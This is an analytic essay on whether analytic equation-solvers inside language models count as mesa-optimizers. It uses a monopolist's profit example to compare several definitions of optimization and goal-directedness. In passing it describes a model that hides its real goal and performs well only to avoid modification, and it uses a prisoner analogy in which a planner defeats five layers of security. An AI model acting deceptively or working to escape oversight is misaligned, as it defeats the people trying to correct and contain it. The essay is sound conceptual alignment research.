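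Gaussian elimination, of which Gauss-Jordan is a variant, raises a different problem. Suppose a firm makes *x* units of one product and *y* of another, and its profit is 80*x* + 70*y* − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives 2*x* + *y* = 80 and *x* + 2*y* = 70. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first leaves 3*y* = 60, so *y* is 20 and *x* is 30. Elimination finds this answer without scoring any pairs, whereas enumeration would have to score 2,500 if each quantity could be any whole number from 1 to 50.

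Elimination also uses no information about profit. If the firm's profit were the negative of that expression, the equations would have the same solution, but that solution would give the lowest profit. The two sellers' equilibrium also comes from a pair of linear equations, and it isn't the best outcome for either firm. When Vendrov says that elimination computes the optimal solution, he assumes that someone has already turned an objective into equations. A supporter of the broad reading should therefore apply that reading to the whole procedure, including this step.

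A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, extends partial routes one stretch at a time. It adds the length of each partial route to an estimate of the distance still to go, often the straight-line distance, and extends the route with the lowest total. Suppose one partial route is 40 kilometres long and ends 50 kilometres from the destination, while another is 30 kilometres long and ends 80 kilometres away. The totals are 90 and 110. If the first can be completed at a length of 100, the algorithm never has to extend the second, since no completion of it could be shorter than 110. Wentworth and Vendrov agree that A* is a search, but Wentworth stresses that it doesn't generate and compare whole routes, while Vendrov stresses how many candidates it evaluates, typically millions in realistic problems.

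Branch-and-bound divides the options into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best one. Suppose a system has tried a quantity of 30 in the single seller's problem and found a profit of 1,500. With 15 units or fewer, the firm would earn at most 80 per unit and 1,200 in total. With 70 to 100 units, it would earn at most 10 per unit and 1,000 in total. The system can discard both ranges, divide up what remains and continue.

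The tighter these limits are, the fewer quantities the system has to try. The tightest limit is the profit itself, written as 1,600 − (*q* − 40)², which shows that no quantity beats 40. A system that started with this expression could rule out every other quantity without trying any, and would in effect be an analytic solver. Vendrov similarly says that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action.

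A gradual change can lead from one kind of thing to another, so solving an equation need not be a search just because branch-and-bound is one and no abrupt change separates them. A system that scores 2,500 pairs does something that a system that scores none does not, even if nobody can say how many pairs a system must score to count as searching.

The missile's guidance computer may also use iteration to evaluate its formula, but this doesn't turn the formula into a search for a heading. The computer needs the square root of 160,000, and it could find this by starting with a guess and repeatedly averaging the latest guess with 160,000 divided by that guess. Starting from 500, this gives 410, then 400.12, then 400.00002. These values aren't possible flight plans. A missile moving east at 300 metres per second and north at 410 would be flying at about 508, which is faster than it can go. The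 method also tests how close each value is to the square root, not whether the missile would hit its target.

### What counts as a closed form

Whether an equation has a closed-form solution depends on which operations are permitted. This is a problem for the view that a system doesn't search if it has a closed-form solution. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?* (1999), considers the equation *x* + *e*^*x* = 0, which has one real solution, at about −0.567. Solving this equation also gives the maximum of −*x*²/2 − *e*^*x*, since it is the first-order condition for that problem.

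Chow proposes that a number is closed-form if a finite expression built only from rational numbers, basic arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms gives its exact value. The definition also covers roots and trigonometric functions, because exponentials and logarithms can express them once complex numbers are allowed. He conjectures that the solution to his equation is not closed-form in this sense, and neither are the five solutions of 2*x*⁵ − 10*x* + 5 = 0. Both claims would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

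Chow's equation does have a closed-form solution if the Lambert function *W* is also permitted. *W* satisfies *W*(*x*)*e*^*W*(*x*) = *x*, so the solution is −*W*(1). Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call *W*(1) a "splendid closed form" and note that the software packages Maple and Mathematica treat *W* like any other well-studied function. They describe closed form as a "community-varying and epoch-dependent notion". They also quote Eric Weisstein's objection that someone could always define a new function to stand for an infinite sum and then call it closed-form.

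A system with *W* in its library can therefore find the maximum at −0.567 with a formula, while a system without it may need an iterative solver. If having a closed form meant that a system wasn't searching, adding *W* to a system's library could stop it from counting as a searcher, even though the computer might evaluate *W* by the same steps the solver used.

The number of repetitions doesn't settle whether a method is a search either. Borwein and Crandall discuss the exact period of a pendulum, which depends on the complete elliptic integral. To evaluate this integral, a computer can repeatedly replace it with an easier one multiplied by a known factor. In their example, three repetitions give ten digits. Unlike the square-root method, this method doesn't improve a guess. Each step restates the problem exactly, and the only approximation comes at the end, when the remaining integral is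 close enough to π/2 to be replaced by it.

Closed form is an even less useful test for neural networks. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each output. Everything it computes in one pass therefore takes a fixed number of operations. It could still calculate the profits for quantities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in parallel and output the quantity with the highest profit. This is enumerate-and-score, but a single finite expression can describe it if "the larger of" is a permitted operation. A researcher who had found the formula for a network's output would still have to find out whether the network had evaluated any alternatives.

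## Whether the objective is represented, and whose objective it is

To be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, a system also needs an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Someone who accepts a broad meaning of "search" could still exclude an analytic solver on this ground. Whether the requirement is met depends on the solver, because some contain the whole profit function and others contain none of it.

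### What each solver contains

Derive-and-solve has the strongest claim to representing the objective, since it starts from the profit function. In the single seller's problem it takes in 80*q* − *q*² and differentiates it, so the whole objective is present while it works. It is less clear whether an input counts as being within the system. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish information about an objective that training builds into a model from information that comes from the model's input, and they suggest that the model may represent the latter less stably. But their definition doesn't require permanent storage. A network that reads a description of a market, works out the profit function and differentiates it has surely represented that function, even if only for one calculation.

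A solver that receives only the first-order condition is harder to judge. If it has the derivative, 80 − 2*q*, it has the slope of profit at every quantity. Integrating the derivative recovers the profit function except for a constant, such as a fixed rent, which doesn't affect the best quantity. If the solver has only the equation 80 − 2*q* = 0, it can't tell from the equation whether the solution is the best choice or the worst, as with the two-product firm's equations.

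A monopolist's first-order condition can also be read as a rule that doesn't involve total profit. *Lecture 4*, notes from a University of Wisconsin microeconomics course, splits the condition into the profit on one more customer and the loss from lowering the price for everyone else. At a quantity of 40, one more unit would bring in about 40 more than it costs, but the price of the other 40 units would fall by 1 each. A firm could expand until the two amounts matched without calculating its total profit.

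The fixed formula (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) contains neither the profit function nor its derivative. *Lecture 4* gives another way to set up the problem, in which the firm chooses its price instead of its quantity. The best price is (*a* + *c*)/2, or 60. This formula doesn't contain *b*, the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price, so a system could always set the right price without even having enough information to calculate the profit.

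### One formula, many objectives

An observer can't work out a unique objective from the formula alone, because the quantity that maximizes profit also maximizes three times profit plus seven, and it maximizes the logarithm of profit wherever profit is positive. When the quantity rises from 30 to 40, profit rises from 1,500 to 1,600, three times profit plus seven rises from 4,507 to 4,807, and the logarithm of profit rises from about 7.31 to 7.38.

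These three objectives rank all profitable quantities in the same order, so they lead to different choices only when there is risk. Suppose the firm can take a sure profit of 500 or a gamble with equal chances of 100 and 1,600. The gamble averages 850, so a firm that maximizes expected profit takes it. A firm that maximizes the expected logarithm of profit values the gamble the same as a sure 400, so it takes the 500.

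Other objectives have the same best quantity but rank the other quantities differently. A manager who hates unsold stock might treat overproduction as ten times as bad as its effect on profit, and the manager's best quantity would still be 40. But if the factory could make only 30 or 45 units, 45 would be more profitable and the manager would choose 30. A system that always outputs the unrestricted optimum therefore gives no evidence about which of these objectives it has, if it has one.

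The formula may not come from a single firm's optimization. The two sellers' equilibrium formula, (*a* − *c*)/(3*b*), also gives the best quantity for a single seller whose price falls by 1.5*b* with each extra unit.

### Objectives that anything can have

The opposite danger is that an objective is too easy to find. If any system outputs *f*(*x*) on input *x*, that output minimizes (*y* − *f*(*x*))² over all possible outputs *y*, because the square is zero when *y* equals *f*(*x*) and positive otherwise. A broken machine that answers 17 for every market therefore "minimizes" the squared distance from 17. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar trivial objective for the bottle cap, which assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else, and they call it neither interesting nor useful.

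*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version of this for systems that act over many steps. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation), some reward function makes that policy optimal. If the policy involves no chance, some reward function makes it the only optimal one, so ruling out ties doesn't help. The problem is worse if the actions a policy never takes may be as good as the ones it takes, because a reward of zero for everything then fits any policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) repeats this well-known example.

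An "implicit objective" is therefore informative only if something restricts which objectives are allowed. One natural restriction is that the objective can't vary arbitrarily with the input. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) study a restriction of this kind in *A characterization of proximity operators*. They ask which rules for turning an input into an output minimize half the squared distance between the two, plus a penalty on the output. The penalty can be any function of the output, but it must be the same function for every input, which rules out the squared-distance trick.

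For a smooth rule defined on a suitable range of inputs, Gribonval and Nikolova prove that such a penalty exists exactly when the matrix of the rule's derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Symmetry means that a small rise in the first input changes the second output by as much as an equal rise in the second input changes the first output. Positive semidefinite means, roughly, that a small change in the inputs never moves the outputs in an opposing direction. They also show that two formulas engineers use to clean up noisy signals, which shrink each measurement towards zero by an amount that depends on its neighbours, generally don't minimize any objective of this form.

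The test also applies to firms, because expanding the square turns the problem into maximizing revenue minus a fixed cost function. The firm with two products had a profit of 80*x* + 70*y* − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*. If we replace 80 and 70 with *m* and *n*, its best quantities are (2*m* − *n*)/3 and (2*n* − *m*)/3. Raising *n* by 3 lowers the first quantity by 1, and raising *m* by 3 lowers the second by 1. The two effects are equal, so the formulas pass. If raising *m* had increased the second quantity, no fixed cost function could have made both quantities optimal.

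Passing a test for optimization doesn't show that anyone has the objective. Suppose two rival sellers share the original market, where the price is 100 minus the total quantity, and their unit costs are 20 and 30. Their best responses are 40 − *q*₂/2 and 35 − *q*₁/2, so they make 30 and 20 units in equilibrium. The two-product firm chooses the same quantities, and the formulas agree for all other values of *m* and *n* at which both firms produce. The equilibrium passes the test because it maximizes a potential function, but the two firms have separate objectives and neither is trying to maximize that function. The equilibrium would fail if the rivals affected each other unequally, for example if the first firm's output lowered the second firm's price half as much as the second firm's output lowered the first's.

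Economists use symmetry in this way to test theories of behaviour. According to *Lecture 3*, from the same Wisconsin course, a differentiable supply function fits profit maximization by a price-taking firm if and only if it meets two conditions: its matrix of derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and multiplying all prices by the same number leaves the firm's plans unchanged. The input formula from Osborne's example, (*p*/2*w*)², meets the price condition because doubling both *p* and *w* leaves it unchanged. A rule that ignored input costs and used (*p*/2)² would fail that condition.

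Demand theory has a similar condition for consumers whose income is adjusted for the change in prices. The condition may not hold for a market as a whole, because the total excess demand of people who each maximize their own utility can take almost any continuous shape. A network that predicted only market totals might therefore fail a symmetry test even if every buyer it modelled was an optimizer.

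Another possible restriction is simplicity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure that compares policies using simple reward functions, such as those that reward only a few states. The squared-distance objective does badly by this standard because it is as complicated as the system it is supposed to explain. But profit isn't much simpler than the formula (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), so simplicity gives little reason to attribute profit maximization to a system that only evaluates the formula. The case for attributing it would be stronger if the same profit function also explained what the system did under limited factory capacity or an unusual tax.

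Even then, the attribution would indicate only how well a formal model fits the system it models, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues of goal attributions in general. This matters here because one objective describes the rival sellers' behaviour perfectly, though neither seller uses it.

### The dispute over "explicit"

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that humans clearly aren't mesa-optimizers under the definition, although they are supposed to be the prototypical example. He wrote that most of the optimization people do is implicit. In the comments he added that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before acting, and that he had little reason to believe it compares them against an explicit objective function.

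A commenter asked whether an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network would count as "explicit", or whether only a function written in symbols would. Barnett replied that information is explicit if someone could extract it easily, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. He thought the distinction mattered in practice because researchers can try to find and check objectives if trained networks contain them explicitly, but this method may not work if they don't.

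Both standards have problems when applied to analytic solvers. Whether information is easy to extract depends on who is looking. An economist who found (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) in a network, with the three inputs labelled, would guess the profit function at once, while someone who had never studied monopoly might not, even though the network is the same. Counting anything encoded in the weights is too generous, because the weights determine the outputs and any outputs minimize the squared distance to themselves, so every network would represent some objective.

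Hubinger and colleagues suggest a better standard when they describe the mesa-objective as the objective "actively being used" in the system's optimization. On this standard, a system represents an objective if some part of the system stands for the objective and the system uses that part to work out its answer. A derive-and-solve system qualifies, but a fixed formula doesn't, even if a skilled observer could infer the objective from it. Humans might qualify sometimes, such as when they compare loans by total cost.

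The standard would still exclude systems whose goals aren't stored so neatly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness, and he thinks the usual worries about AI can apply to systems with messy goals, just as humans with messy goals can be dangerous. A system can therefore fail the second requirement because of how it is built and still have goals.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) goes further and questions whether goals should be thought of as objective functions. An objective function has to score every possible state of the world, and Ngo thinks such functions usually depend on fairly simple features. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of the finished building but may have no meaningful way to score every other building. Ngo calls such an idea a goal-model because it resembles a model of the world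 but represents how someone wants the world to be.

Ngo describes the idea as still fairly inchoate, and it can't yet replace the 2019 wording. But if he is right, a system could have a goal without having an objective function for researchers to find. A seller that simply tried to keep its output at 40 would be an example, whether it got the number from a formula, from calculus or from its owner.

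### Editing the objective

If what matters is whether a system uses an objective, researchers could test this by editing the part of a network that seems to hold the profit function and checking whether the output moves to the edited function's optimum.

If they raise the unit cost from 20 to 30, derive-and-solve and the fixed formula both move from 40 to 35, because both use the unit cost, so this edit doesn't distinguish them. Changing the shape of the objective is more revealing. Suppose they add a cost of *q*³/30. The first-order condition becomes 80 − 2*q* − *q*²/10 = 0, which gives a best quantity of 20.

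The fixed formula has no parameter for a cubic cost. The researchers could make it output 20 by changing *b* from 1 to 2, but this would work in only one market. When *a* − *c* is 30, 80 or 150, the best quantities with the cubic cost are 10, 20 and 30, while the altered formula gives 7.5, 20 and 37.5.

Tripling profit and adding seven does not change the best quantity, so a system that responded to this edit would not be using the component as an objective, or not only as one. Reversing the sign should make a large difference, because the best quantity becomes the one with the biggest loss. If the firm can make anything from 0 to 100 units, that quantity is 100, where it loses 2,000. A solver that also compares the ends of the range would output 100, while one that only sets the derivative to zero would still output 40.

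| Edit | New optimum | Solver that only sets the derivative to zero | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the profit and add 7 | 40 | 40 | No profit function to edit |
| Raise the unit cost to 30 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Add a cost of *q*³/30 | 20 | 20 | No place for this cost |
| Reverse the sign, with 0 to 100 units allowed | 100 | 40 | No profit function to edit |

The solver in the third column represents enough of the objective to respond to most changes in it, but not enough to distinguish profit from loss. A solver that takes uphill gradient steps does better because it would move away from 40 unless it started there.

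A failed test would be hard to interpret, because the network might spread the profit function over many components, and editing one of them would then only damage the calculation. A successful test would be stronger evidence, because the output would have to change to the correct value in many different markets. But it would show only that the network uses the profit function to find the optimum, not why it computes the optimum.

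### An objective inside a prediction

Suppose a language model is completing a business article about the single seller, and the next word is the number of units the firm decided to make. The model might differentiate the firm's profit and arrive at 40, and every edit in the table might work as expected. But the model would output 40 because such an article is likely to contain that number, not because making 40 units is profitable.

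The two reasons lead to different outputs when the firm makes a mistake. If the article has already mentioned that the firm's accountants wrongly believed each unit cost 40, the firm probably made 30 units, the most profitable quantity by their figures. A good predictor would therefore output 30, while a system that chose its outputs to maximize the firm's profit would output 40, since making 40 units would have earned the firm 100 more.

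For the predictor, profit is a modelled objective, one it uses to predict someone else. A held objective governs the system's own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction about the base objective, and credit it to Paul Christiano. A model may acquire the base objective as its own goal, or it may only represent that objective as part of its information about the world. They were concerned about a model that represents what training rewards and performs well only to avoid modification, while optimizing for something else.

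*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest on designing AI systems that accept correction, applies the distinction to language models. It argues that a model can produce text in which someone pursues a goal without having that goal itself. An ideal predictor would have no goals beyond its next prediction, and any attempt to bring about some later result would appear as a bias in its probabilities. This follows from assuming the predictor is ideal, so it isn't evidence about any real model. The entry also accepts that an ideal predictor could write out a dangerous plan if it was predicting someone who would write one, and that the plan would be just as dangerous to anyone who followed it.

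### The model, the subroutine or neither

It isn't obvious what, if anything, is the optimizer when a predictor solves a firm's profit problem. If solving counts as searching, the 2019 definition, read literally, covers the whole model, since the model contains both the solving procedure and the profit function. The definition doesn't require the objective to govern the model's final output.

A mesa-objective, however, has to be the criterion a model uses to choose between its outputs, and a predictor doesn't use profit in this way. If it did, the accountants' mistake wouldn't change its answer from 40 to 30. If we called the whole model an optimizer, the only objective anyone had found in it would not be its mesa-objective.

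There is a better case for saying that the subroutine optimizes profit, because the profit function determines the answer inside it. Engineers would call it an optimizer, as they do software that solves whatever problem they give it. But the subroutine may receive a firm's profit in one article and a charity's aims in the next, so it has no lasting objective of its own. The 2019 definition also wasn't meant to apply to parts of networks.

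The remaining view is that nothing here is a mesa-optimizer. The model outputs predictions, and although training scored it on prediction, it needn't represent that score. On this view, the model computes an optimum as it might compute the date of an eclipse, as a fact about the world that it needs to predict the next word.

A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* gives an example that seems at first to count against this, involving three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escaping. Carol reads, works and talks to people, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends about half an hour in total watching the guards and exploring the prison, and another half hour each night thinking hard about how to get out.

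Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but from the prison architect's point of view he is much more like Alice. If five layers of security each work 90 per cent of the time, Carol has only one chance in 100,000 of finding all of them open. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once, and he will take only somewhat longer than Alice to find it. The commenter concludes that explicit optimization for a misaligned goal matters if it explains a significant part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

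This is a good reason not to excuse a model just because it solves optimization problems only occasionally. But Bob's planning is dangerous because he means to carry out the plan. Suppose a fourth prisoner is writing a novel about an escape. She watches the same guards and thinks just as hard every night, but her plans go into the book. An architect who could see only the half hour of thinking couldn't tell her from Bob, yet she is much less likely to escape. The predictor is like the novelist. The novelist isn't quite as safe as Carol, because Bob might read the book, and because she now knows how to escape and might change her mind.

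The most sensible verdict is that the subroutine optimizes profit in the ordinary engineering sense, but the predictor as a whole isn't a mesa-optimizer with profit as its objective. Someone who prefers the literal reading can call the whole predictor an optimizer, but would then need another word for a model that chooses its outputs to increase profit.

### How a modelled objective could become a held one

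Suppose developers put the predictor in charge of a shop and train it further with a reward for profit. It can already work out the most profitable quantity from a description of a market, so training might only have to connect that answer to the orders it places. In that case, a researcher who examined only the solver before and after training would find the same profit function and the same calculus.

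Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility for the base objective. A model might first learn the base objective as a fact about the world, and training might then alter the model's own objective so that it "points to" that knowledge. They doubt this would happen often, because a model that already understood the base objective might have become deceptive by then. This argument applies only to a model with lasting goals of its own, so it doesn't apply to a pure predictor that has none.

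*On Goal-Models* also makes the change seem small. Ngo borrows from theories of the brain that treat both beliefs and goals as models that generate observations and actions, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly "predicting" actions. If the same kind of representation can serve as either, researchers can't tell from its content whether it is a belief or a goal. They would have to find out how the rest of the system uses it.

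A user can also get goal-directed behaviour out of a predictor without further training. A commenter on Ngo's post describes decision transformers, predictive models trained on records such as games. The user specifies a result, such as the player winning, and the model outputs the moves that would be likely in such a game. It plays reasonably well without a reward or utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it is still predicting what a player would do. Given that a firm had a record year, a predictor would output the quantity such a firm probably produced, which might reflect a lucky rise in demand more than a wise decision. Profit would affect its output only through the user's description of the result.

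It is unclear which kinds of training keep prediction separate from goals. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests that training on human feedback often doesn't, and notes that such training made OpenAI's GPT-4 worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right. It adds that this doesn't confirm goal-seeking, because there are other possible explanations, such as unstable training methods. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (March 2026) argues that mixing the two undermines both, but its evidence is mostly informal observation of people, including its author.

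The misinformed firm allows a direct check. After the extra training, the model should order 40 units for its own shop if that is the most profitable quantity, but it should still answer 30 when a user asks how many units the firm with the mistaken accountants will make. A model that gives both answers has profit as an objective when it runs the shop and only models that objective when it predicts the firm. If it gives 40 in both cases, profit may have begun to govern its predictions too, or it may have become worse at predicting people who make mistakes.

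## What other definitions of optimization say

A system that doesn't meet the 2019 definition could still count as an optimizer under another. The main alternatives are based on how good the outcome is, whether the system recovers from disturbances, whether assigning it a goal helps predict its behaviour, and whether it works out each answer afresh.

### How small a target the answer hits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by how unlikely a result at least as good as the one achieved would be without it. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the share of outcomes at least that good.

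Suppose the single seller can make any quantity from 0 to 51.15 units in steps of 0.05. That gives 1,024 options, which we treat as equally likely without optimization. Only one of them, 40 units, earns the full profit of 1,600, so a system that outputs 40 gets 10 bits. The method doesn't affect the score, so a stored answer or a lucky guess would also get 10 bits.

Yudkowsky seems to have intended this. According to a reply under the post, evidently his, the measure doesn't describe a particular way of searching, since one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds at once. One commenter suggested that with a program that plays provably correct checkers, the game might require no optimization power, because anyone with the program can solve it as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another reader thought it odd to call something an optimization problem only until someone has the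 solution. A later comment distinguishes power from effort, which helps here because the formula takes three arithmetic operations and enumeration takes 1,024 profit calculations, but they achieve the same result.

The measure uses only the ranking, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. A quantity of 40.05 loses only a quarter of a cent if profit is in dollars, yet its score is only 8.4 bits, because three options are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a version that accounts for the size of the differences, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. One attempt measures each outcome against the worst outcome, but then adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can push any score towards zero.

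Manheim doubts the measure because it depends on the number of states. If the seller could choose quantities in steps of 0.025, there would be about twice as many options, and the same decision would score 11 bits. If any quantity were possible, the formula would select a single point in a continuous range and score infinitely many bits. The iterative solver from the earlier example would score 5.8 bits after 20 steps and gain about 0.3 with each further step, although by then it would be losing only 0.21 of the profit.

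His other complaint is that the measure suggests an optimizer draws outcomes at random and keeps the best. Gradient descent concentrates on one region and never ranks the whole space. In a comment on Manheim's post, Demski replied that the measure still basically makes sense, but the random-search model behind it doesn't. Analytic solving supports Demski's view. Random draws would take 1,024 attempts on average to hit 40, while the formula gives 40 without any draws.

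An observer still has to supply much of what the measure needs. Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that optimization power is fairly objective for a selection process, whose options and scores are explicitly given, but subjective for a controller. The fixed formula contains no list of options and no profit function, though it isn't a controller either. The score also depends on the baseline. If a quarter of sellers would make 40 units anyway, and we use that as the default probability, the same answer gets only 2 bits.

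### Whether the system recovers from a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it ends up at the bottom even if someone nudges it on the way, but a bottle cap doesn't qualify, because a water molecule outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

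Flint's main computing example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate during the run, the later steps correct the error. The seller's iterative solver does the same. If its trial quantity is changed to 100, the next two steps bring it to 88 and then 78.4, and it ends up close to 40 again.

A fixed formula has few intermediate results that could be disturbed. One is the difference *a* − *c*, which is 80. If someone changes it to 90 during the computation, the answer is 45, and no later step corrects it. Derive-and-solve has more intermediate results, but an error in its algebra also carries through to the answer. Flint gives a feed-forward network that recognizes faces as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system, and a formula evaluated in one pass seems not to be one either.

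A computer running the formula does have a starting state, and its output cell ends up holding 40 whatever number it held before. In that sense, the computer reaches one target from many starting points. But a program that always wrote 17 would meet the definition on the same grounds, and this kind of robustness doesn't extend to the calculation itself.

Enumerate-and-score only partly meets Flint's definition. Suppose it scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units in that order, recording the best so far, and someone resets the record to 10 units and a profit of 700. If this happens before the program scores 40, it still answers 40, but if it happens afterwards, only 50 is left to try, so it answers 50. The clearest example of a search under the 2019 definition is therefore less robust than gradient descent, and Flint's definition doesn't divide systems by whether they search or calculate.

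The formula becomes part of an optimizing system when someone applies its output repeatedly. Suppose a manager evaluates it every Monday and adjusts the factory's production to match. If a breakdown cuts production to 25 units, the next adjustment brings it back to 40. The optimizing system here is the factory, the manager and the formula together.

However, a note on the wall reading "40" would work equally well. If the unit cost rose to 30, a manager following the note would keep returning to 40, although the best quantity would now be 35. Flint's target doesn't have to be the best outcome for anyone. Two sellers who take turns applying their best-response formulas are also an optimizing system. If one of them jumps to 50 units, the other responds with 15, the next responses are 32.5 and 23.75, and the two eventually return to their equilibrium of 26.67 each.

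A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argued that its definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Unless the definition requires learning, the reviewer wrote, the risks from optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming. The note on the wall clearly doesn't meet this requirement. The formula can handle different prices and costs, but only in one kind of market and only if someone supplies them.

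Flint warns that the question "is X an optimizer?" may not always have an answer. He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Researchers applying his approach to a language model with a profit solver inside would ask whether the model and everything connected to it move reliably towards some target, rather than which part is the optimizer.

### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

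Dennett (1971) proposes a different test in *Intentional Systems*. He calls something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example is a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. An opponent can predict its moves better by working out the best move for a player who wants to win. Dennett thinks this intentional stance is useful when we have reason to assume that a system is well designed, and when predicting its behaviour from its design or physics is impractical. He isn't claiming that the computer really has desires.

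Someone who knows the seller's market but not the formula can predict every output by assuming that the system wants profit. That assumption doesn't help someone who has the formula, because they can predict the same outputs with three arithmetic operations. Dennett accepts that the assumption can help one person and not another, because he defines an intentional system relative to the person making the predictions. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description makes the goal unnecessary. For example, we don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always does.

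Derive-and-solve is a better candidate. Tracing its algebra for an unfamiliar profit function might take pages, but anyone who can find the best quantity another way, such as from a graph, can use the supposed goal to predict its answer. They can also correctly predict what a solver that checks the limits will do when the factory's capacity is 30 units, but not what a formula without built-in limits will do.

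In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett illustrates what he calls the unity condition with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. It isn't credible that a physiological account would reveal what these behaviours have in common, so describing them all as seeking food adds understanding. The fixed formula meets this condition poorly because one simple mechanism already accounts for all its outputs. A shop owner who changes suppliers, advertises or cuts production as circumstances require meets it much better.

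MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to quantify Dennett's idea. Given a utility function, they model a system at each possible level of success as behaving as randomly as it can while still achieving that level. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than a uniformly random guess does. In their example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit.

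A seller that always picks the single best of 1,024 quantities gets 10 bits, the same as its optimization power. But on this measure a seller that always picks the worst quantity also gets 10 bits, because that would be just as hard to do by accident. A solver that only sets the derivative to zero could therefore get the maximum score for finding the largest loss. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to anything worse than random would fix this. Their score also can't identify a unique goal, because the manager who hates unsold stock has the same single best quantity, 40.

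They also prove that a decision scores zero if it can't affect the utility. A language model that writes "40" in an article about a past decision can't change the firm's profit, so it scores zero with respect to profit even if it found the number by calculus. If the same model ran a shop and always chose the most profitable of 1,024 quantities, it would score 10 bits. The score can therefore be used to tell these two uses of the solver apart without looking inside the model. The score would be less decisive if the firm read the article and acted on it.

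*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* mentions a related test by Orseau and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a system is well described as an "agent" rather than a "device". Both descriptions can give the same predictions for the seller's formula, so the result would depend mainly on how likely each description was assumed to be beforehand.

### Whether the system computes each answer afresh

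Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022). A direct optimizer computes the best response to a new situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortised optimizer does most of its computation in advance. It learns a function from problems to solutions by training on examples, then evaluates that function for each new problem. The name refers to spreading the computation used in training over many uses. Scoring 1,024 quantities in each of a million markets takes about a billion profit calculations, while the formula needs three million arithmetic operations.

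The fixed formula therefore belongs at the amortised end, although it isn't typical of amortised systems. Millidge expects such systems to stay close to their training data and become unreliable far outside it, but a network that had learned (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) exactly would be right even at prices far beyond any in its training, as long as the market was of the same kind.

Derive-and-solve fits Millidge's definition of direct optimization because it takes in a profit function and works out an answer for that case. It doesn't fit his account of how direct optimizers work, because differentiating a quadratic and solving the result doesn't take substantial iteration or search. Millidge writes that direct optimizers typically need both, which makes powerful ones hard to fit into networks that carry out a fixed number of steps.

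Commenters on Millidge's post disputed this requirement. One thought it came from the study of tree-like searches and said that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another described search as only one way to get direct optimization, and asked how to classify a system that writes a program to solve the problem. Derive-and-solve is hard to classify for the same reason when it leaves *a*, *b* and *c* as letters, because it optimizes directly once and produces a formula that can be used for every later case.

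A trained network could combine amortised and direct optimization. If training taught it to differentiate and solve, its parameters would encode a learned function that contained a direct optimizer. Millidge suggests, with some uncertainty, that mesa-optimizers are direct optimizers inside amortised functions. For tree search, "direct optimizer" merely restates the 2019 definition, since both terms describe a system that chooses its outputs by optimizing an objective as it runs. Whether the same is true for derive-and-solve depends on whether direct optimization has to involve search. If search is required, Millidge's distinction gives no independent reason to include or exclude analytic solvers. Otherwise, his category is broader than the 2019 definition and includes derive-and-solve.

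### The verdicts compared

The table applies the four accounts to one run of each procedure on the single seller's problem. If a manager keeps applying the output to a factory, all five procedures can be part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

| Procedure | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Intentional stance | Direct or amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 10 bits | No | Little use, because the answer is already on file | Amortised |
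| Fixed formula | 10 bits | No | Useful only to someone who doesn't have the formula | Amortised |
| Derive-and-solve | 10 bits | No | Useful when the algebra is long | Direct, unless direct optimization requires search |
| Iterative solver | 10 bits, once 40 is the nearest option | Yes | Useful when there are many steps to trace | Direct |
| Enumerate-and-score | 10 bits, if 40 is on the list | In part, because it can't recover after passing 40 | Useful when the list is long | Direct |

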